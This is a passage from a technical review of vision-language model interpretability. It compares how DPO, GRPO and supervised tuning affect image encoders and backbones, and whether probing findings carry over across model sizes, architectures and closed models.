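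The style of the answers seems to explain part of DPO's advantage over supervised tuning. When 80% of the examples had long answers or unfamiliar formatting, the average score after supervised tuning fell from 62.2 to 53.2, while the average after DPO stayed stable. When Song and colleagues kept only pairs whose preferred answer had fewer than 30 words, DPO's advantage shrank from 1.9 to 0.8 points with one backbone and from 1.7 to 0.5 with another. They did not probe the encoders from these runs, so it is unclear whether the DPO-trained encoder's advantage shrinks too.

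Two results suggest that DPO improves the encoder, rather than supervised tuning harming it. With more post-training data, the encoder's probe accuracy rose under DPO but not under supervised tuning. Adding a supervised loss to DPO also gave almost the same probe accuracy (50.2%) as DPO alone (50.5%), compared with 48.5% for supervised tuning, so imitating answers does not necessarily harm the encoder. However, the supervised run used a learning rate five times as high as the DPO run, which could have harmed the encoder by itself.

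DPO also trains on rejected answers, which supervised tuning never sees. The number of answers does not explain DPO's advantage, since DPO on 3,000 pairs beat supervised tuning on 40,000 examples. But the content of the rejected answers might, because a rejected answer can show a specific visual mistake. Song and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and suggest extending supervised tuning to use negative examples. Until someone does, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of DPO's loss from that of the rejected answers.

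They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with GRPO and, separately, with supervised tuning. ImageNet probes on the encoder's own output reached 53.9% after GRPO and 52.0% after supervised tuning. This check matters for the dispute because Zhang and colleagues used the same model and algorithm.

### Probes during GRPO

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately in four environments. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid without falling into holes. In EzPoints, it combines two playing cards to make 12. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and in Navigation, it looks for objects in simulated rooms. After 150 steps of GRPO, its success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban.

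A model can win more games through better planning alone, so the researchers also tested its perception with simple questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contains. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these questions by up to about 11 points, but supervised tuning on 2,400 expert games per environment did not raise it.

They then trained nonlinear probes to answer the same questions from the hidden states at 11 checkpoints, including the original model. The table also includes the results of their repeat of the FrozenLake experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B. Layer 35 is the last layer of the backbone.

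| Model and property | Image encoder, range (%) | Layer 17 (%) | Layer 35 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, holes in FrozenLake | 65.6–68.9 | 80.6 → 93.3 | 80.6 → 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, boxes in Sokoban | 20.7–23.6 | 47.9 → 63.6 | 46.4 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, holes in FrozenLake | 70.6–74.4 | 78.9 → 85.0 | 88.9 → 91.7 |

One fifth of the 900 FrozenLake images and 700 Sokoban images are for testing, so the percentages come from 180 and 140 images. In FrozenLake, layer 17 gained 23 correct images by checkpoint 8, then ended at 91.7%. The standard error of that 12.8-point gain is about 3.5 points if the two probes err independently, and smaller if they tend to fail on the same images. Sokoban's 15.7-point gain has a standard error of about 5.9 points. The choice of test images would not easily explain either gain. The FrozenLake gain at layer 35 (nine images) and both gains in Qwen3-VL-4B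 (11 and five images) are less certain individually, though all are positive.

The small test sets are a bigger problem for the encoder. In FrozenLake, the encoder's probe accuracies range from 65.6% to 68.9%, a difference of six images, and each has a standard error of 3.5 points. A two-point improvement, like the one Song and colleagues found on ImageNet, would amount to fewer than four images. If the probes before and after training disagreed on 10% of the images, the standard error of the change would be 2.4 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 1,000 test images.

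### Why the encoder scores lower than the backbone

Even before training, the encoder probe is far less accurate than the probe at layer 17. The backbone gets all its information about the image from the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain information that the encoder probe misses. The encoder probably spreads information about the holes across many patch vectors, as it did with the lines in Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams. Zhang and colleagues do not describe how they combine the patch vectors for the probe, and averaging them could make an exact count harder to recover.

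A flat curve for such a probe shows that the total count did not become easier for that probe to extract. The encoder could still have learned to separate holes from ice more clearly. In Sokoban, the probe is only slightly more accurate than guessing among seven box counts (14.3%), so it could hardly detect a loss of information. In EzPoints, encoder accuracy was already between 97.8% and 100%, which left little room for a gain. Zhang and colleagues say that stable accuracy does not rule out drift in the representations.

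The encoder's stability is informative only if its weights could change during training, and their paper does not say whether they could. Their code builds on verl, a library for reinforcement learning. verl's guide to training settings, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, lists the option to freeze the image encoder as off by default. The encoder was therefore probably trainable, unless the researchers changed this setting or used a version with another default. The small fluctuations in probe accuracy don't show that the encoder changed, because refitting a probe from a different random start could also produce them. Comparing the encoder's weights at the first and last checkpoints would show whether it did.

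### The attention shift

To explain the backbone's improvement, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention image tokens receive:

attention ratio = average attention per image token / average attention per token of any kind

During training, this ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358 for image tokens and fell from 2.698 to 2.660 for text tokens. If every token counts as either image or text, these ratios imply that the image makes up about 72% of the tokens and that its share of attention rose from 24.5% to 25.8%.

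The researchers then tested whether more attention to the image would help a model that had not been trained with GRPO. In the second half of the backbone, they added a constant λ to the attention score of every image position, which multiplies its weight by e^λ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. They chose λ by cross-validation. The table shows the accuracy of the model's answers.

| Environment | No change | Bias towards image tokens | Bias towards text tokens |
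|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.9 | 33.9 | 23.3 |
| EzPoints | 82.2 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| Sokoban | 25.0 | 27.9 | 24.3 |
| Navigation | 78.8 | 80.5 | 78.8 |

The first three gains correspond to nine, two and four images. Together, these gains and the losses from the text bias suggest that attention to the image matters, but they don't show that GRPO works mainly by increasing it. The smallest positive λ the researchers tried, 0.25, would raise the image's share of attention in an average head from 24.5% to 29.4%. That increase is nearly four times the shift during GRPO, yet the bias recovered only part of GRPO's improvement.

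The bias also leaves the relative weights of the image tokens unchanged, so it cannot direct attention to the patches that show holes. GRPO could have learned to do that without much effect on the total attention to the image tokens. Adding the bias to models already trained with GRPO still improved their FrozenLake answers by 3.9 to 7.8 points, so GRPO had not achieved everything the bias could.

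Before training, the probe at layer 17 decoded the number of holes correctly in 80.6% of the images, while the model answered correctly in only 28.9%, another large gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. The probe's accuracy at layer 17 also rose during GRPO, so the backbone made the count easier to decode as well as making better use of the signal that was already there.

### Training or copying only some parts

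In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) also locate the change in the backbone. They compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning for three model families based on Qwen2.5-VL. In all three, tokens in the written reasoning attended more to the image afterwards, mainly in the middle and late layers. This supports Zhang and colleagues' finding of an attention shift, although Li, Li and Zhou's tasks were mostly mathematical problems instead of games.

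Li and colleagues then repeated GRPO for one model family with a third of the backbone's layers frozen. They counted an answer towards "vision" if the model was right with the image but wrong with a black one, and towards "image and description" if it was right both with the image and with a text description of it. The last column covers mathematical problems without images.

| Model | Vision | Image and description | Text-only mathematics |
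|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| GRPO, all layers | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| GRPO, early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| GRPO, middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| GRPO, late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

They conclude that the gains depend on changes in the middle and late layers. Their numbers support this only weakly. With the late layers frozen, the model still gained six of the eight points on images and descriptions, and all eight on mathematics. The scores are all whole percentages. If each comes from 100 questions, its standard error is between 4 and 5 points.

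Copying layers between checkpoints also gave mixed results. When Li and colleagues copied the middle and late layers of the model trained with reinforcement learning into the checkpoint from before that training, the score for images and descriptions rose by 3 to 5 points in all three model families. But in one family, copying only the early layers raised that score by 10 points and the mathematics score by 19.

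None of these experiments isolates the image encoder. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) comes closer by applying reinforcement learning to the encoder alone, which brought minimal improvement on the COCO photographs. Training the encoder and backbone together produced large, unstable gradients in the encoder, so the main experiments froze the encoder and connector. These results suggest that the gains come mostly from the backbone, but unstable training is a poor test of what an encoder could learn.

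In *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025), freezing the encoder raised the average scores of two InternVL models with 38 billion parameters. *ASTERISM* (2026) also freezes the encoder, along with the connector, while training three VLMs with a modified form of GRPO, so any gain in those models has to arise in the backbone.

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on geometry diagrams and asked separately about single facts, such as which angle measures 50 degrees. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the answers to these perception questions and made the models less sensitive to changes in how a diagram was drawn. These results do not show which part of the model changed, because they could come from a better encoder or from a backbone that reads the same visual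 tokens more accurately.

### Reconciling the two results

| | Song and colleagues, DPO | Song and colleagues, GRPO | Zhang and colleagues, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | SigLIP2 with Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
| Training | 20,000 preference pairs | 1,500 steps | 150 steps in each game |
| Encoder trainable | yes | yes | probably |
| Comparison | supervised tuning | supervised tuning | same model before GRPO |
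| Probe task | ImageNet, patch labels | ImageNet, patch labels | holes, boxes, cards, objects |
| Encoder result | higher by 1.8 to 2.0 points on ImageNet | higher by 1.9 points on ImageNet | no clear change |

The difference in comparisons alone could explain the disagreement. If supervised tuning lowers the encoder's accuracy by two points and reinforcement learning leaves it unchanged, both studies would get the results they report. Zhang and colleagues had supervised models from the same four environments, so probing those encoders would be a quick check of this explanation.

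The algorithm and the model are less promising explanations, because Song and colleagues also found an advantage with GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Run length may matter, since their run was ten times as long and the encoder may change slowly. However, their DPO advantage appeared after only about 78 updates, so a long run is not always necessary.

The training data and probe tasks could also matter. Preference pairs about photographs can reward an encoder for distinguishing a floral pattern from plain cloth. A game on a grid of ice and holes does little to reward such distinctions, and a reward at the end of a game does not show which visual detail the model missed. Even if the encoder did change, a probe for the number of holes might not detect the change.

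To decide between these explanations, researchers could train Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO three times from the same checkpoint, once with the encoder frozen, once with only the encoder trainable, and once with everything trainable. A fourth run would use supervised tuning. They would probe the original encoder and all four resulting encoders on ImageNet and on several thousand game images, and repeat each run with different random seeds. Running the whole experiment twice, training first on the games and then separately on questions about photographs, would separate the effect of the training data from that of the probe task.

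They should also swap encoders between the original VLM and the one trained with GRPO. If the original VLM answers better with the trained encoder, that encoder has learned something the original backbone can use. If the trained VLM does just as well with the original encoder, its gains do not depend on changes in the encoder, even if a probe can detect some. If both models do worse after the swap, that would mean the encoder and backbone had adapted to each other, which neither study could have found by probing them separately.

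## Which findings carry over to other models

Researchers usually probe a single training run of a VLM with a few billion parameters. Their findings can carry over to another model in several ways. The same pattern may appear, it may appear at the same layer, a measurement may give a similar value, or a probe trained on one model may work on the other.

Each kind of finding needs its own evidence that it carries over. Palacios and colleagues found that class grouping peaks near the middle of the backbone in all three of their models, but the peak is at layer 12, 16 or 20, which is 38%, 50% or 56% of the way through. The pattern carries over between these models, but the layer number and relative depth do not. A trained probe is the hardest to carry over, because it works only if the other model has hidden states of the same length and encodes the property along the same directions.

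### Another seed or another size

A model is most similar to one trained the same way with a different random seed. Two such runs of LLaVA-1.5 have more in common than two networks trained from scratch, because both start from the same CLIP encoder and Vicuna weights. Their details still differ. When Krojer and colleagues repeated their connector training, the share of readable visual tokens hardly changed, but about half of the nearest words were different. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, cite early studies of networks that started from different random weights, in which individual neurons rarely matched between two networks, although groups of neurons covered similar subspaces.

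Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3-VL in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* and found that changing a model's size can overturn one result while preserving another. Qwen3-VL passes image features to its backbone by more than one route. The ordinary visual tokens enter at the input, which the paper calls the main entry. At the later entries, the model adds features from intermediate layers of the image encoder to the outputs of the backbone's first three layers.

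Du and colleagues recoloured one red object in a photograph blue and sent the edited version through either the main entry or the later entries, while the other route carried the original. They then asked for the object's colour and, as a control, the colour of an object they had not edited. They used 64 photographs with two edits each. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 65% of answers about the edited object changed to blue when only the main entry carried the edit, and none changed when only the later entries did. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 74% and zero. After subtracting the effect on the control question, the main entry's effect ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 across the five model sizes, without rising steadily with size. The later entries' effect was at most 0.02.

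The 8B and 32B models differed in another test. Blurring an image of stripes in both routes lowered each model's accuracy on the stripes' orientation by 50 points. Restoring sharp features through the later entries alone recovered 48 points in the 32B model but only 8 in the 8B model. A researcher who studied only the 8B model would have concluded that the later entries can hardly repair this kind of damage.

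### Another backbone

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, compared backbones by changing the wording of a question and observing the effect on a probe. They showed each model photographs of dogs and asked whether the image showed an animal, to be answered with yes or no. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the dog's breed from the hidden state at the last token. They then kept the probes fixed and applied them to new photographs with three kinds of altered prompt:

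- New wording replaced "image" with "picture", or "show" with "feature". The meaning and the correct answer stayed the same.
- New content replaced "animal" with "plane", so the correct answer became no.
- A new answer format asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no.

The researchers kept only photographs where the model answered both the original and the altered prompt as expected. None of the questions is about the breed, so a drop in the probe's accuracy indicates that the prompt changed the hidden state in a way that affects the probe.

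In the first four layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the altered prompts barely changed accuracy. In the layers after that, even a new verb lowered accuracy, by about 40% at layer 13. From about layer 14, accuracy recovered for new wording but stayed low for new content. For the new answer format, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fell again. Yu and Lee interpret these changes as four stages, which they also find in two other VLMs.

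| Stage | Effect on the probe | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | LLaVA-NeXT-Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | little effect of any change | 1–4 | early layers | 1 |
| Integration of wording | new wording lowers accuracy | 5–11 | middle layers | 2–10 |
| Reasoning | accuracy rises for the new format | 12–15 | 10–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer formatting | new content lowers accuracy, new wording does not | from 16 | late layers | 21–28 |

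LLaVA-NeXT has four times as many visual tokens as LLaVA-1.5, different instruction data, and a backbone of the same design pretrained on different text. The stages occur at nearly the same layers in both models, which is good evidence that none of these differences strongly affects them, unless their effects cancel. Qwen2-VL goes through the stages in the same order, but grounding takes one layer instead of four and reasoning takes about eleven instead of four. Yu and Lee attribute this shift to the backbone's architecture. However, Qwen2-VL also differs from the LLaVA models in its tokenizer, pretraining text and image encoding, and a single comparison cannot show which difference moved the boundaries.

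The measurements also don't fully support the names of the stages. Because the probes are fixed, a new word could lower their accuracy simply by shifting every hidden state in the same way. Training new probes on the altered prompts would test this. The 40% drop from a new verb occurs at layer 13, within the reasoning stage, so the stages also overlap. Palacios and colleagues' interventions suggest that LLaVA-1.5 can do nearly as well without whatever visual information reaches the last token in layers 1 to 4.

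Yu and Lee tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that feed visual tokens into the backbone's input. They note that the stages could shift or blur in Chameleon, which mixes image and text tokens from the first layer, and in the BLIP models, which combine image and text before the backbone.

### Another route for the image

Du and colleagues' study shows how much the route can matter. Besides Qwen3-VL, they tested Granite Vision and the original DeepStack model, which introduced the design with several entries. DeepStack uses a CLIP encoder and a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna backbone, as LLaVA-1.5-7B does, but its later entries carry a higher-resolution view of the image. The first two columns of numbers give each route's effect on answers about the recoloured object, minus its effect on the control question. The other columns give accuracy on 1,838 questions about object attributes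 when all features of one route are set to zero.

| Model | Effect of main entry | Effect of later entries | Accuracy, both routes (%) | Later entries zeroed (%) | Main entry zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.65 | 0.00 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 72.8 | 71.9 | 67.6 |
| Granite Vision | 0.18 | 0.27 | 73.3 | 51.6 | 11.7 |
| DeepStack | 0.05 | 0.59 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 76.1 |

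The later entries decide most conflicts in DeepStack and none in Qwen3-VL. Yet DeepStack loses at most 3.5 points when either route is missing, so a model may not depend on the route that decides its conflicts. Accuracy also depends on what replaces an entry. Granite's was 11.7% when Du and colleagues set its main entry to zero and 69.8% when they set it to its average.

The later entries in Qwen3-VL also affect its answers. When they carried the wrong stripe orientation, they changed 20% of the 32B model's answers if the main image was sharp and 81% if it was slightly blurred. Without the conflict, the model answered every question correctly in both cases, so its accuracy did not reveal the difference.

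A result about early layers therefore means something different in these models. In LLaVA-1.5, the hidden states at image positions after layer 3 contain only what the backbone has computed from the connector's output. In Qwen3-VL, they also contain features added from the image encoder during the first three layers. If a probe's accuracy rises over those layers, the backbone may have computed something new, or the added features may have supplied it. Skipping those layers would remove image information as well as processing. Repeating the probe with the added features set to zero would help separate the two explanations, and Qwen3-VL-8B still answers almost as well without them.

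Du and colleagues tested nine checkpoints, and seven favour the main entry. These seven are the five sizes of Qwen3-VL and two Cosmos3 models derived from it, which Du and colleagues note are not independent architectures. Only one of the three lineages tested favours the main entry.

A rough formula for how much independent evidence n related models provide is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between results within a lineage. If ρ is 0.9, seven checkpoints count for about 1.1. The same correction applies elsewhere. Two of Yu and Lee's three models are LLaVA models, and the nine controlled models in the LatentLens study combine only three backbones with three encoders. MMDiff's three VLMs come from three families, so they provide more independent evidence than three sizes of one model would.

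### Images before the end of language pretraining

Some developers start training on images before the language model has finished training on text. These models never have a finished text-only backbone, so researchers cannot compare them before and after image training as they can with LLaVA-1.5.

In *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) trained 300 models to test when to add images. In the main comparison, they took copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model from several points in its text training, trained each for 28 billion more tokens on a mix with 10% image captions, and then tuned it on LLaVA's instruction data. Adding images 80% of the way through text training gave the best scores, about 2% higher on average than adding them to the finished language model. With no prior text training, adding images lowered scores on both vision and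 text tasks.

The finished model's learning rate had to be raised again before training continued, while the 80% checkpoint kept its original schedule. This difference, rather than the timing of the images, could explain the advantage. The 80% model had also trained almost entirely on text before instruction tuning, with image captions making up less than 0.1% of its training tokens.

Keh and colleagues measured only benchmark scores. Probing their models, which began image training at different points, would test whether image representations still align with text representations in middle layers that text training has already organised, or whether starting image training earlier changes which layers they align in.

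### The case for convergence

Findings could carry over even between unrelated models if separately trained networks tended towards the same representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks with different training data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons to expect more capable models to be more alike: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, large networks are better at finding the best solution, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

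They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of separate events. A certain kind of contrastive training leads to vectors f whose dot products satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

Here P(a, b) is the probability that events a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, the logarithm is ln 5, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities are the same for both, so an image model and a text model learn the same dot products up to a constant. Apart from that constant, their vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

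In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. Real captions do not meet these conditions because they leave out much of the image. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the models' representations can agree only to the extent that images and texts share information.

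"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision and language models using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. It measured the average share of an image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model that matched its caption's ten nearest in a language model. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, but the best score was only 0.16. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

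### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) describes most of this evidence as observational and coarse. Two studies from 2026 then examined the measurements themselves.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can look more alike by chance. CKA's upward bias with few images is stronger for models whose hidden states contain more numbers. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. A 24-layer and a 32-layer network, for example, give 768 scores to choose from. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the best score each time, and rescaled the real score s as

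(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where τ is the 95th percentile with shuffled captions. Negative results count as zero. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbourhood overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether those neighbours are meaningfully close. In a set of 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a particular car may just be another vehicle. When they searched 15 million items, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models with the same type of input kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in large searches. Agreement between images and text remained stable only if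 the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not fine distinctions.

Another of their tests supports this less clearly. They correlated the rankings of distances in the two kinds of model and compared the correlation with that for pairs of vision models. Across all ImageNet photographs, the correlation for image-text pairs was 51% to 58% of that for vision pairs. Within single classes, where only fine distinctions matter, it was 77% to 85%.

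Researchers also disagree about whether language models still become more similar to vision models as they get stronger. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levelled off for recent models on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it continued when the captions were accurate and informative. Across 21 language models, the correlation between accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU and overlap with a vision model was 0.66 for detailed human captions and 0.46 for Wikipedia captions. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide (about 0.32 to 0.85 and 0.03 to 0.74), so the effect of the captions is uncertain. The true uncertainty is larger still because many of the models are related.

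With good captions, the overlap between image and text models exceeded 0.3, which is higher than the overlap between CLIP's own image and text vectors. Models with the same type of input reached about 0.5. Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so the objection about fine distinctions still applies. *From Plato to Aristotle* looked for shared structure beyond nearest neighbours and found more than chance would produce, but did not establish that it increases with model size.

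Other critics object to the claim about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so models cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even perfect similarity between two models' representations cannot settle what those representations are about. For example, a hidden state that occurs for dogs and sometimes for foxes might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or dogs and foxes together.

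The broad categories that models share are a reason to expect that probes can decode object classes in many VLMs. They give little reason to expect that probes can decode arrow directions or exact counts, and no reason to expect that a property appears at the same layer across models or that models use it in the same way.

### Moving a direction between models

Murphy and Brostow tested something closer to the transfer of a trained probe. For every word t in a model's vocabulary, they computed the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

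v = Jᵀu

Here u is the word's row in the output matrix, and J measures how a small change at that layer affects the final hidden states, averaged over many texts. A rotation was fitted on 1,446 words to map a language model's directions to the corresponding directions at the output of Qwen3-VL-2B's image encoder. The test objects were not among these words.

They then took the difference between text-only Llama-3.1-8B's directions for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it and added it to the patch vectors of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL answered that it saw an elephant. In another test, they placed two dog photographs side by side and applied the change to only one half. Across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half in 92% of trials, and in none when the rotation was fitted to shuffled words.

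Part of this success can be explained without deep similarity between the models. On whole photographs, the rotated directions worked 87% of the time, but simple word vectors based on which words occur together in text worked 51% of the time. The added vector also made Qwen3-VL name the new object in 26% of trials with a plain grey image. Qwen3-VL was trained on a lot of text, so the shared arrangement may come more from language than from vision.

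Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers that had never seen text. Rotated directions from a language model still raised the score of the intended class, but only 23% as much as the classifier's own directions did. They found no sign of a shared arrangement of these directions for DINOv2 or its successor DINOv3, which were trained without text or class labels.

The same approach could show whether probes carry over between models. A researcher could fit a rotation between the hidden states of two VLMs on photographs without people, then apply it to a shirt-colour probe trained on the first VLM. If the rotated probe worked on the second VLM, the two models would encode shirt colour in matching ways. Training a new probe on the second VLM would not show this, because that probe could succeed even if the encodings didn't match.

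### Closed models

Developers of closed models can run these experiments themselves, and Anthropic has published a few relevant results on its Claude models. In 2024, its researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that was active for both written mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether features capture what the model computes.

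In *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied drawings made of text. Willison (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, quotes their description of a feature that is active for the eyes of a face drawn with keyboard characters, for eyes in SVG, a code for drawings, and for eyes in ordinary prose in several languages. Anthropic's team presents such notes as preliminary. The examples are all text, so they show a concept shared between ways of writing about or drawing an eye, but they don't show that text and photographs share it.

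The bridge feature agrees better with open-model research, since *Line of Sight* also found shared features in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. That study measured how the proportion of shared features changed with depth, but a single example from Claude is not enough to estimate that proportion or how it changes. The example also does not show how training produced the feature, and Claude 3 Sonnet is several generations old.

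Outsiders can test a closed model only through its inputs and outputs. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) ran such a test on 11 open models. It paired photographs with captions describing something else, then asked each model what was in the image or what was in the caption. The score is the share of valid answers that came from the requested source minus the share from the other. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to the maximum of 1, many smaller models did poorly, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero. Models whose software places special marker tokens around the image generally did better than models without them.

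Anyone could give the same test to a closed model, but the score would not show how the model tells the sources apart. Hua and colleagues investigated this in three of the open models by removing or swapping the markers. Performance fell but stayed above chance, and the models could still report the image's content well. They mostly recognised images by the visual tokens and relied on the markers more for captions. Users of an online service usually cannot remove such markers because the service adds them automatically.

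Behavioural tests can still rule out some explanations. If a closed model gives the same answers with a blank image, it is not using the image for those questions. But if it fails to report an arrow's direction, an outsider cannot tell whether the information is missing or is present but unused, as seems to be the case in Qwen3-VL-8B.

Inference from open models is weakest for closed models because several unknowns combine. Keh and colleagues list Gemini among the models trained on images from early on using undocumented procedures. Its users do not know how much of the training involved images, or whether image features enter at one layer or several. Size adds uncertainty, since Qwen3-VL's ability to recover from blurred stripes changed sharply between 8 and 32 billion parameters. It is reasonable to predict that a closed model encodes common objects in a decodable form, but there is no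 comparable support for predicting that it does so at layer 16, or that instruction tuning changed its middle layers most.
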